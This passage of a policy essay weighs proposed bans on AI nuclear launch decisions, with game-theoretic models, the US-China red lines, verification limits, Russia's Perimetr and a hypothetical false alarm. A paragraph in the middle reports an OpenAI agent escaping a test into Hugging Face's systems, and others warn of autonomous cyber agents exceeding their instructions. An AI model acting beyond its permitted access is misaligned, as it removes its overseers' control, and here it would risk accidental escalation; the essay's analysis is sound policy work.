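So far *v* has been fixed, but it also depends on what a state believes about its rival. Suppose two states each value automation at 6, and a rival's automated system would leave a state 10 units more exposed because the rival could strike before anyone had time to respond. Automating its own launch would remove this exposure, so automating is worth 6 against a rival that keeps people in charge and 16 against one that doesn't. A state that is unsure which kind of rival it has will automate if it thinks the chance that the rival has automated is above 40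 percent, the point at which the expected benefit (6 + 0.4 × 10) equals the expected loss of 10. The rival reasons the same way, so two states that would both rather keep people in charge can each automate out of suspicion and end up at −14. A believable pledge would help both states a lot, since it would only have to bring each one's estimate below 40 percent.

The AI tracking that China and Russia fear can have the same effect. Kimball (2026), director of the Arms Control Association, warns in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that this tracking could push frightened states to build more weapons or strike early in a crisis. A frightened state would also have more reason to automate its retaliation, even if its rival had never considered automating anything.

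Better software could strengthen the temptation to automate. If it halved the risk of an accident, *qL* would fall to 5, and a state that valued automation at 6 would gain 1 by automating. If both states automated, each would end up at −4. A promise that requires no sacrifice today, because nobody trusts the machines, could therefore constrain both states later, which is a good reason to make it early. But if the risk fell to a fifth of its original level, both states would gain from automating and would have a reason to abandon the ban.

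It is hard to say which of these cases describes real governments. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow the idea of an algorithm launching a nuclear weapon by itself, though they have not formally renounced it. This suggests most see little value in automating the launch. Russia may be an exception. The summary of ChinaTalk's podcast episode *Nukes and AI* includes the claim that the United States doesn't need an automated nuclear chain of command but Russia does. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to send a retaliatory order if its leaders were dead.

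Suppose automation is worth 6 to the United States and 25 to Russia. The United States would not automate anyway, so it would lose nothing under a ban, while Russia would give up a gain of 15. Russia would have no reason to sign unless the United States also reduced Russia's fear of losing its ability to retaliate, for example by limiting missile defence. This could explain why Russia insists at the UN on discussing AI together with strategic stability, though doing so would also be a convenient way to delay.

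### The red lines on offer

In September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Washington, Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, proposed specific rules in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both took part in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks.

According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command networks (NC3) or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The country under attack might then have only minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered the attack.

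AI systems outside the military have already gone beyond their instructions. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, cites a case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A Chinese open-source model helped contain it. If an American military agent accidentally entered a Chinese early-warning network during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing would have little reason to believe it was an accident. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Breaking Defense (2025) that automated attacks of this kind on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) should be "at the top of the list" in talks between nuclear states.

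Jiang proposed red lines against an AI system deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and against an AI system autonomously attacking nuclear command networks. He also wanted protection for civilian infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents. He called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries could not use the term to justify different amounts of machine autonomy.

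The rule on cyberattacks is attractive to armed forces because it restricts them so little. Under Sisson's version, an American president and Xi could still order attacks on each other's command networks. The rule would prevent some accidents, but it would do little to reassure a state that fears a deliberate attack on its ability to retaliate, and that fear makes automated launch attractive.

A ban on *all* attacks against NC3 would go further. If automation is worth 15 to a state and 6 of that comes from the fear of such attacks, a ban it trusted would lower that value to 9, below the expected loss of 10, and the state would have no reason to automate. The wider ban would therefore make the ban on AI launch decisions easier to keep. But it would be much harder to negotiate, because cutting an enemy's communications is an ordinary aim in war and some NC3 networks also carry conventional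 orders.

Even the narrower rule would need careful drafting. An officer might start an operation against an air-defence network and leave an AI agent to choose its own route through the enemy's systems for several days. If the agent reached a nuclear command network, a human would have started the operation but nobody would have chosen that target. The risk is greater where conventional and nuclear systems share equipment. Kimball notes that the Pentagon plans to integrate the two, and that a country might see a cyberattack on its conventional command system as a threat to its nuclear forces. To avoid this, each side would have to tell the other which networks were off limits, and so reveal part of what it most wants to hide.

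A rule limited to cyberattacks would also miss physical ones, such as a drone that finds and destroys an early-warning radar by itself. Jiang's wording seems broad enough to cover drones. But the proposals are for a US-China agreement, so they would not bind other states that could carry out such an attack.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. In China, the obvious office to handle them is the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which is formally responsible for both AI and nuclear weapons. The Straits Times reports that responsibility in Washington is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. Both governments are also wary of anything that might slow their own technology. When Sisson ranked the military uses of AI that the two countries might govern first, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua praised the effort but raised a similar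 difficulty, warning that strategic rivalry was hindering genuine dialogue (Xiao, 2025, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*).

The Arms Control Association wants more than Sisson and Jiang do. Kimball calls on nuclear-armed states to commit to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, preferably in a binding agreement, and to build "firebreaks" into their command systems. A firebreak is an automatic barrier that stops any step towards nuclear use unless a human approves it. For example, AI software used for early warning would have no physical connection to missile launch systems. He would also keep AI from choosing targets for nuclear war plans or new targets during a nuclear war.

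The firebreak proposal is more precise than most government pledges. Governments can disagree about what "human control" means, but whether a cable connects the warning computer to the launch system is a matter of fact. The proposal's weakness is that, even without a connection, an officer can believe the computer's mistake and act on it.

The other requests in Kimball (2026), *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, have less chance of success. Kimball calls for military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and for independent audits. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for Resolution 80/23, which asked for less. He also wants these states to stop planning for prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Giving up prompt retaliation would reduce the temptation to automate, because a state that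 does not need to fire back within minutes gains little from a faster machine. But it would also change nuclear strategy as a whole, which goes well beyond a narrow ban.

In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome with a similar aim. According to Kimball, they urged governments to act now, with help from AI developers and researchers, to avoid recklessly integrating AI into nuclear operations. Such an appeal can put the subject on the agenda, but nuclear-armed governments still have to agree on what counts as reckless.

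### Starting with confidence-building

Supporters of a more modest version of the case accept that rivals share an interest in avoiding accidents but doubt that they can agree on any ban for now. They would begin with confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and notices of incidents, which do not limit anyone's weapons.

The article in War on the Rocks gives several reasons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and the great powers have shown little interest in a successor. AI has civilian as well as military uses, which makes cheating hard to detect, and states do not want to reveal what their systems can do. They are also reluctant to accept limits while nobody knows how much military advantage AI will bring. In the two-state example, such a government does not know whether *v* is 6 or 25 and would rather find out before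 it signs.

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, also doubts that the old treaty model will work. That model suited two superpowers, but there are now three leading nuclear powers, with unresolved disputes in several regions. Polarised politics in Western democracies and strongman rule elsewhere could block a treaty or stop governments from carrying it out. The centre sees more hope in smaller measures on AI, because governments already worry about the technology and have begun discussing it.

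Analysts disagree about whether AI moves too fast for diplomacy. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, note that the technology may have changed by the time negotiators finish. They suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control because countries are still working out what they want from AI, and they point to confidence-building measures instead. Perry World House considers this concern overstated because armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would stay relevant for years. The centre adds that AI's commercial origins help, since negotiators can refer to partly public testing standards without exposing secret programmes.

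Perry World House is probably right about nuclear command systems. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses of AI in planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But rules on autonomous cyberattacks could go out of date sooner than rules on nuclear command, because a military unit can install a new AI agent much faster than it can rebuild an early-warning network.

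The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, also favours starting with measures against accidents, because they would not put unrealistic limits on military innovation. That matters in Washington, where President Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage. Beijing suspects that American rules on technology are meant to preserve American dominance. Neither side has much reason to object to a hotline on these grounds.

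Jiang wants his hotline for cases in which machines react to each other. One country's defensive software responds automatically to suspicious activity, the other country's software treats the response as an attack and retaliates, and the exchange speeds up before any officer understands it.

Xiao suggests an even smaller first step, naming emergency contacts in each country's relevant agencies, which could grow into a fuller crisis system. She argues that neither government is ready for more, because much of the knowledge about advanced AI is in companies and universities while the authority to manage a crisis belongs to officials. The official on duty might therefore be unable to explain why an AI agent had misbehaved.

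The existing military hotline between the United States and China has a poor record. The Straits Times cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days or longer. That delay would make a hotline useless when leaders have only minutes to act. An AI hotline would probably need a few messages that a duty officer could send without approval, even if the only one at first was "we did not order this and are investigating". However, a government might send that message falsely to gain time for an attack it had ordered.

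Confidence-building measures are also easy to abandon. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. War on the Rocks adds that negotiations can become an end in themselves and distract from military risks. Still, the article argues that even a broken measure can be useful, because a rival that suddenly stops behaving as expected gives some warning of trouble.

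How much these measures can achieve depends on what automation is worth to the states. If two governments would each keep people in charge so long as the other did, better communication could be enough to prevent a race to automate. But if automation is worth 15 to each, each could gain 5 by automating in secret, and a hotline would not change that. They would need a ban, and each would need a reason to believe the other was keeping it.

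## The case that such bans would be empty or exploited

Sceptics doubt that rival governments could ever have good reason to believe each other about launch decisions. They think states will promise only what they already meant to do, the few governments with a motive to automate a launch will refuse to sign or will cheat, and outsiders won't be able to detect the cheating. On this view, a ban would change nothing for most states, and would restrain only the honest ones among those with a motive to automate.

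### Easy promises

States keep most of their treaties, even though they rarely punish each other for breaking them. By the early 1990s some legal scholars and political scientists had concluded that punishment matters little, and that most breaches come from vague wording, limited capacity or events outside a government's control. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that the record does not support this conclusion.

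In one analogy, a school board member attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. Both orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestra that rehearses less may simply have switched to easier music. Governments also choose which treaties to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break, so a good record of compliance may only mean that they made easy promises.

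Downs and colleagues call an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently than they would have without it, and they expect deeper agreements to need heavier punishments. In their worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent will hold if each country answers a violation with two periods of high tariffs. Even punishment that lasted forever could sustain a cut of no more than about 37 percent.

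Several arms treaties look shallow by this measure. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, reduced the number of launchers but let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent, roughly as both sides had planned. The 1991 START treaty was much deeper, cutting the warheads it covered by about 40 percent. But the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, so it's hard to say how many warheads Moscow would have kept without the treaty.

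A ban on AI launch decisions looks shallow too, at least for the United States. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and then at the White House, told ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found it weird when he suggested in mid-2021 that the government promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. They wondered why anyone would do such a thing. He thinks the pledge got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review partly because they had more important concerns. They would presumably have fought it if it had threatened anything they wanted to build.

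McGuire would accept a red line against fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems for the foreseeable future, partly because they might add very little to what the United States already has. He sees little prospect of going much further, because he says the military advantages of automation make the Pentagon uncomfortable about drawing red lines anywhere else. This fits the sceptics' argument that officials accept bans only on things they don't want.

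However, Downs and colleagues accept that the argument loses its force where states have no incentive to cheat and only need to coordinate. In the two-state example, both governments would rather keep people in charge, but each can automate because it suspects the other will. If each trusted the other to keep a ban, the ban would change what both did and so count as deep, even though neither would gain by breaking it. A promise that is easy to keep is therefore still valuable in this case, provided the rival believes it.

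A pledge might also bind later governments. The Trump administration opposes international AI rules generally, but it renewed the Biden administration's pledge in its 2026 report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference. Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy on Biden's National Security Council, also told ChinaTalk that a Pentagon spokesman had recently denied any plan to let AI decide on nuclear use. This is only weak evidence that the pledge constrained the administration, which would have said the same things without it if it had never wanted to automate that decision.

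China's record is less encouraging. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, points out that Beijing affirmed human control over nuclear decisions in 2024, but its 2025 white paper returned to an older, broader phrase, "relevant weapon systems". She concludes that China's position is open to change. A future leader who wanted to automate these decisions would face some consequences for breaking a public promise, but only if the wording was clear enough for people to notice the breach.

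### Fear of losing the leader

The usual reason for automating a launch is fear of a decapitation strike, an attack that kills a country's leaders before they can order retaliation. McGuire thinks the United States has little reason to automate because it has planned extensively for such an attack, has backups and trusts its officers to carry out an order. He thinks removing people would add substantial risk for very little benefit. By his count, only Russia has automated these decisions. He thinks it did so because its leaders don't trust their own people to use the weapons and have a less professional military, not because they saw a great strategic advantage.

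He is referring to Perimetr, also known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019), by a Russian security expert who served in the Soviet Air Force, gives a different account of its purpose, which is to guarantee a retaliatory strike even if an attack has destroyed the chain of command and killed the missile crews. The order would normally go through a system called Kazbek. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a briefcase that can send a code, and the missile forces need the code from at least two of them. Perimetr is the backup in case Kazbek and the other command networks are gone.

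According to the Russian defence ministry's website, the system was introduced in 1986. In 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed in a newspaper interview that it existed and was still on combat duty. Ryabikhin adds that its characteristics and capabilities are otherwise unknown, and that much of what people believe about it comes from rumours in the Western media.

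Accounts of Perimetr generally agree that it uses command missiles, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast the launch order in flight to the surviving missiles in silos and submarines. It is less certain who or what fires the command missiles. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, describes three duty officers in a bunker and sensors that detect the light, ground shocks and air pressure of nuclear explosions. *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge*, an opinion article in The Citizen, gives three conditions: the leadership must already have put the system on alert, contact with the leaders must have failed, and the sensors must indicate a nuclear strike. Even then, the officers had to authorise the launch. Ryabikhin, however, mentions an unconfirmed claim that AI software runs the central part of the system.

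Perimetr may even have made a mistaken launch less likely, a view The Citizen attributes to Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who worked on the system. A leader who sees a possible attack on his screens has only minutes to decide, and if he waits and the attack is real, he may die before he can respond. With Perimetr switched on, he can wait for better information. A mistake is still possible, but much of that danger moves from a frightened leader to the sensors and officers relied on to determine whether his silence means he is dead.

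Whether Perimetr would breach a ban depends on the wording. If officers still have to fire the command missiles, people make the decision, and the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on in 2024 would probably allow the system. The 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France is stricter because it requires human involvement in every action critical to *executing* a decision. Once the command missiles were in the air, the surviving weapons could launch without any crew's approval. If software fires the command missiles by itself, Perimetr would clearly violate a ban on automated launch decisions. It might not violate a ban that mentioned only AI, because a simple circuit combining a few sensor readings could start a nuclear war without meeting most definitions of AI.

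Decisions made in advance are also hard to classify. If a leader switches Perimetr on during a crisis, perhaps hours before any attack, his government could argue that this choice satisfies "human control". To rule that out, a ban would have to require a person to decide on launch after the attack had begun. But a state that fears a strike on its leaders wants a system that can retaliate without that decision.

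North Korea has been more open about its plans. Its 2022 law requires retaliation under a prearranged plan if an attack endangers the command system. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* quotes the wording: "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". This wording does not mention a machine, and in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, the analyst Ankit Panda suggests it may mean that a senior official would authorise the strikes if Kim Jong Un died.

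North Korea's revised constitution supports his reading. Cole (2026) reports in *North Korea drops new constitution* that the country's assembly amended it in March 2026 and that the text appeared online in November. According to South Korean intelligence, Article 89 allows Kim to delegate the use of nuclear weapons to a command whose members he appoints. Bulin suggests in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* that the change was a response to American actions earlier in the year. US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and in February Israel, with American support, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and about 40 senior military officials. These attacks gave Pyongyang clear reason to fear a strike on its own leadership.

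Nobody can tell from the text of North Korea's law whether officers or a computer would carry out its launch plan. If a computer would, the law describes exactly what a ban on AI launch decisions should forbid. If officers would, the law does not conflict with such a ban, but it would still be dangerous, because a commander who lost contact with Kim after a cyberattack or a power failure might conclude that the war had started.

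The fear of exploitation seems overstated for a ban on AI launch decisions. If Russia or North Korea automated these decisions while the United States kept its promise, Americans would face a greater risk of accidental war, but they would face that risk without a ban too. On McGuire's account, Washington would have given up almost nothing. The fear is stronger for a ban on autonomous attacks against command networks, because a complying state would give up a military option that a violator could keep.

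### Silos and software

Inspectors cannot rely on a check of software the way they can rely on a count of missile silos. A silo takes months to build and satellites can photograph it, so an inspector who counts a hundred today can be fairly sure there will be about a hundred next week. But the same program might recommend a launch to an officer or send the order itself, depending on one setting that a technician could change after the inspectors left. An engineer can also copy the program to another machine within minutes.

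Inspecting the software might not show whether a state is complying either, because people often can't trace how an AI model reaches its conclusions, which Su and colleagues discuss as the "black box" problem. An inspector would also have to find the right machine. Vaddi calls the way armed forces are integrating AI a well-kept secret, and nuclear command networks are among the most secret parts of any armed force.

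Governments have good reasons for this secrecy. A state loses fairly little by showing a rival its missiles, and may even want the rival to count them, since the missiles are there to deter. But showing its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems would reveal how to defeat them. Inspectors might learn which links carry the launch order, how long the backups take to start and what readings the sensors treat as an attack. An enemy could use this knowledge to cut the links or fake an attack. Su and colleagues also warn that corrupted training data could distort an AI system's output, so even a description of where the data comes from could help a saboteur.

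Analysts have had to piece together the basic structure of China's nuclear command from unofficial sources. According to a report Saalman cites, nuclear orders would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, and command posts are underground, mobile and airborne. An inspector who confirmed such details would give American planners a list of targets. The United States publishes far more about its own system, and Saalman notes that this difference makes it hard to compare the stages at which each country applies human control.

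Inspection would be hardest to arrange in the states where it mattered most. A government that expects to lose its leaders and communications early in a war has the strongest motive both to automate nuclear command and to keep inspectors out. Its refusal would be weak evidence of cheating, because a state with a fragile command network would refuse inspection whether or not it had broken the ban.

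### What cheating would have to cost

Deterring a cheat depends on both the chance of detection and what happens afterwards. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain:

*p* × *F* > *g*

Here *p* is the chance that the rival finds out, *F* is the loss that follows and *g* is what the cheat gains.

In the two-state example, a state that valued automation at 15 gained 5 a year by automating alone. Suppose it does this secretly for one year, then its rival finds out and automates too. Each state then gets −5 a year instead of the zero it got under the ban, so the cheater loses 5 for every year the response lasts.

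| How long the rival's response lasts | Penalty (*F*) | Chance of detection needed to deter a gain of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 5 | No chance is high enough |
| 2 years | 10 | More than 50 percent |
| 10 years | 50 | More than 10 percent |
| 20 years | 100 | More than 5 percent |

A poor chance of detection can therefore be enough to deter cheating if the response would last for decades. This assumes governments care as much about losses in twenty years as about losses today, and few do. Long responses also make mistakes more damaging. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated and abandons the ban for good, the ban has only about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years, even if both sides comply fully.

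The rival also has to be willing to respond to violations. Downs and colleagues give the example of the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics held it back from responding to the ones that officials knew about or suspected. Two of its own aircraft carriers also weighed nearly 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000. The strategist Fred Iklé had made the general point in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", which Downs and colleagues use to argue that openness matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes.

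The temptation to cheat may, however, be smaller than the table implies. A state that automates because it fears decapitation usually wants its enemies to know, since a secret system can't discourage an attack. North Korea presumably published its clause for this reason. If 9 of the 15 units of benefit came from deterring the enemy, a hidden system would be worth only 6, less than the expected accident loss of 10, and cheating in secret would leave the state worse off. Deterrence can't be the only motive, because the Soviet Union kept Perimetr secret for years. If Yarynich was right, part of that system's value was that it calmed Soviet leaders, which didn't require the Americans to know about it.

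### What a rival could check

An inconclusive check can still be useful. In the case where two states automate out of suspicion, each will keep people in charge as long as it thinks the chance that the other has automated is below 40 percent. Suppose a state starts at 50 percent, then runs a test that an honest rival always passes and a dishonest one passes half the time. If the rival passes, the estimate drops to about 33 percent, which is low enough. Deterring a state determined to cheat would take much better evidence.

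The easiest place to start would be written descriptions of launch procedures. Each government would state who can order a launch, how crews confirm the order and which steps a machine may perform. Some of this is already public, as Ryabikhin's account of the Russian briefcases shows. Writing it down would force officials to be precise about what "human control" leaves vague, such as whether an order can launch a missile without any action by its crew. A description could not prove that the real system matches it, but if a defector later produced evidence that it didn't, the government couldn't claim that everyone had misunderstood its terms.

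A government could go further and build a mock launch centre, with no connection to its real network, for the rival's officers to test. They could simulate an attack, cut the link to the leader and see whether any order went out before a person acted. The test would show that the government knew how to build a system that required human action, and how that system behaved when parts of it failed, but not that the real launch centres used the same design. Engineers could compare a digital fingerprint of the demonstration software with one from the real machines, but the host would have to supply the second fingerprint from inside a classified network and could fake it.

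Kimball's proposed firebreaks, which would block any step towards nuclear use without human approval, would be somewhat easier to inspect. A host might show inspectors a single point where warning data could pass to the launch system, and cover everything else in the room. The inspectors could confirm that this connection was missing or needed a person's approval, but not that there was no other connection elsewhere in the building.

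Another option is hardware that requires human action. If two officers must turn separate keys at the same moment, software alone can't complete a launch. Inspectors could examine the switches at a random sample of launch sites and confirm that a launch there required a person to act on the day of the visit. They couldn't rule out a motor installed later to turn the keys, or tell whether the officers had any real choice.

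Russia would find this check especially hard to accept. Perimetr is meant to launch missiles after their crews have died, so a rule requiring a living person at every silo would defeat its purpose. Ryabikhin reports that Russia's latest command system is designed to send orders directly to the launchers. Moscow might more easily accept a human switch in Perimetr's bunker, since the officers there may already have one. But foreign inspectors would need access to one of the most secret places in Russia to check it.

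Intelligence services can intercept messages, watch exercises and recruit officials without the host's permission, and they might notice that crews had stopped training for a step that a machine now performed. The public, at least, can be slow to learn about such a system, as it was with Perimetr. Karakayev's confirmation came about 25 years after the system was introduced, and outside experts still disagree about how much it does by itself.

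Open sources help a little. Saalman surveyed technical, media and industry reports and found that they give a more balanced picture of American and Chinese AI than official documents do. Such reports can show that AI helps guide a missile or interpret a radar signal, but they usually can't show who has the power to send the launch order.

An engineer who had installed forbidden software could reveal much more. But whistleblowers take far greater risks in Pyongyang, Beijing or Moscow than in Washington, so a cheating democracy would probably be easier to expose than a cheating dictatorship. This is one of the sceptics' better reasons for expecting a ban to favour dishonest states. Even a government that learned the truth from a spy might keep quiet, because publishing the evidence could get the spy killed.

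Several weak checks could still deter cheating when combined. If three independent checks each had a 20 percent chance of exposing cheating in a given year, there would be about a 49 percent chance that at least one would succeed. In the example above, that would be enough to deter cheating if the rival's response lasted three years. Real checks would not be fully independent, since a state that can fool inspectors is probably also good at fooling spies.

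None of these checks has yet become part of an agreement. War on the Rocks notes that the new US-China dialogue on AI has no means of verification or enforcement. The Bulgarian news site Actualno, summarising a November 2026 New York Times report, says there have been no official negotiations on the 2024 pledge since Biden and Xi made it.

### Relying on a lead instead

A government that can't check its rival's promises may prefer staying ahead in AI to accepting a ban. Better AI could let it detect an attack sooner, protect its command network against intruders and perhaps uncover a rival's secret programme. It would keep these advantages even if the rival broke its promises. A ban might put some of them at risk by covering useful systems or by requiring the leading state to explain how its systems work.

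American officials often describe AI as a competition. War on the Rocks quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and VOA reports that he said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Saalman notes that the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan acknowledges new national security risks, including nuclear ones, but puts competitiveness ahead of regulation. According to Rediff, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the Trump-Xi understanding on human involvement and said in the same interview that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

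These officials do not reject talks, however. Before the September summit, Bessent said it was very important for the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". None of the officials claims in these statements that an American lead would stop another country from handing its launch decision to a machine.

McGuire also wants the United States to keep its lead, but he doesn't think the lead makes every agreement unnecessary. At a Council on Foreign Relations panel, he said China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. According to VOA, he thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, though he sees some value in dialogue for building confidence.

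His red line on nuclear weapons is narrow: the president must make the initial decision to use them. He calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong", because he expects AI to greatly improve early warning and detection. Once nuclear weapons are flying, he expects leaders to delegate, and he thinks AI might then make many decisions, possibly including some about further nuclear use. He also wants other countries to adopt similar standards of safety and reliability, since accident-prone systems elsewhere would be "very bad for us". An American lead in AI wouldn't solve that problem, because better American software can't fix a faulty Russian or Chinese system.

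A lead can also make the problem worse. According to Actualno's summary, the New York Times report drew on more than 100 studies by Chinese civilian and military researchers. Some of these researchers worry that better tracking of China's missiles could make a first strike look feasible to decision-makers in Washington. The report also suggests that fears that its smaller arsenal is vulnerable could make Beijing less willing to accept limits on it.

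Vaddi explains why Washington is unlikely to offer reassurance. In calmer times, he says, countries might agree not to threaten each other's missile submarines. But American strategy includes attacking an enemy's nuclear forces if a nuclear war begins, so the United States would not want to give up the ability to find them.

The same technology could eventually threaten the United States. McGuire is "profoundly worried" that AI will make submarines much easier to detect, and says the country can't count on hiding its own over the next five to ten years. Vaddi doesn't think such a breakthrough is close. If McGuire is right, the United States could lose some confidence that it could always strike back, and automated retaliation might start to look useful to Washington too. The promise, which Pentagon officials once thought too obvious to need making, would then require the United States to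 give up something of value.

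## The case that a ban on AI launch decisions misses the main danger

Critics of a narrow ban see the main danger before the launch decision, in the software that detects missiles, summarises intelligence and proposes options. They may well be right if Pentagon officials thought it too obvious to promise that AI would never order a nuclear launch. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, counts automated launch authority among the gravest risks, but says it is well understood and "relatively easy to proscribe". He worries more that AI will give leaders false confidence in the information they act on. In the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient".

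### How close AI has come to nuclear decisions

American doctrine gives nuclear command five functions: managing forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing forces. A ban on AI launch decisions would restrict decision-making and perhaps the direction of forces, but it would not cover planning or monitoring. It would also miss systems outside nuclear command. Shanahan points out that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and that a huge number of ordinary military networks feed or could feed into them. For example, Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to recognise objects in images, isn't part of nuclear command. But if it mistook a fuel truck for a missile launcher, the error could still reach a president's briefing.

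Accounts differ on how far nuclear-armed states have gone in integrating AI. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any of them intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications or formal decision procedures, though he thought its use in neighbouring systems was "all but certain". In August 2026 Kimball wrote that nuclear-armed states were rapidly integrating AI into their nuclear operations. Both could be right, since "operations" covers much more than the command network.

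Saalman gives more specific examples. General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop. The Pentagon had already announced trials of text-generating AI for uses including command and control and decision support. In China, a state missile company began work in 2015 on software that recognises targets and combines data from several radars. India's Rafale fighters, which can carry nuclear weapons, have equipment that processes aerial images up to 100 times faster than earlier models.

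None of this shows that AI now judges whether a missile attack is real. Su and colleagues report that China is building a network of early-warning radars and satellites, but that nobody has yet directly linked AI to it. The critics are therefore partly making a forecast. It is a reasonable one, because some states plan to launch their missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them, and any state that wants to react that fast will be tempted to let software do more of the work of assessing attacks. The United States keeps the option of launching this early, known as launch on warning. Outside analysts attribute a similar posture to Russia, and Washington says China may be moving the same way. Yang Chengjun, a retired Chinese missile officer, said in 2020 that China could react within a few minutes and retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed.

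### A false alarm in 30 minutes

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents. In a hypothetical state that keeps its missiles in silos and plans to launch on warning, a leader could keep the promise of human control and still act on a machine's mistake.

| Minute | What happens | What the leader never sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A satellite picks up 12 bright points over the rival's missile fields. They are sunlight on high clouds. | The original image |
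| 2 | Software classifies the points as missile launches. | That "reflection" scored almost as high |
| 5 | A language model condenses the day's 400 intelligence reports into six paragraphs. | A report that the rival's leader is on a family holiday |
| 8 | An officer reads that an attack is 94 percent likely. He has two minutes to confirm the warning, and does. | How the software reached 94 percent |
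| 11 | The leader joins a conference call and hears the same figure. | That the officer had nothing else to go on |
| 14 | Software ranks three ways to retaliate by how many missiles each would save. | The option of waiting, which the software left out because it saves none |
| 17 | Ground radars should by now have detected warheads, but have found nothing. Software attributes this to jamming. | The empty radar screen |
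| 20 | This is the last moment to launch before the warheads are due. The leader picks an option. | Any evidence against an attack |
| 30 | No warheads arrive. | |

The sentence Biden and Xi agreed on in 2024 would not have prevented this launch, because the leader made the decision. An officer also confirmed the warning, so a government could argue that it had kept the broader 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France.

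Warning systems guard against such mistakes by comparing sources. According to Su and colleagues, the United States identifies an attack from several independent sensors. Shared software can undermine that independence. Suppose the chance of a real attack in a tense hour is 1 in 10,000. A satellite system detects 99 percent of real attacks, but in an hour without an attack it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. False alarms would be about ten times as common as correct ones, so after a single warning, the chance of a real attack would be only 9 percent.

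| Evidence | Chance that the attack is real |
| --- | --- |
| A satellite warning | 9 percent |
| A satellite warning, and a radar warning from a separate system that is equally reliable | 99 percent |
| A satellite warning, and a radar warning through shared software that repeats half of the satellite's false alarms | 16 percent |

With either kind of radar warning, the leader hears that two sources agree. He can't tell 99 percent from 16 percent unless someone tells him whether the same software processed both signals. Shanahan warns that errors can spread this way across connected systems, and that leaders may not know AI has shaped what they see.

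### What Petrov had in front of him

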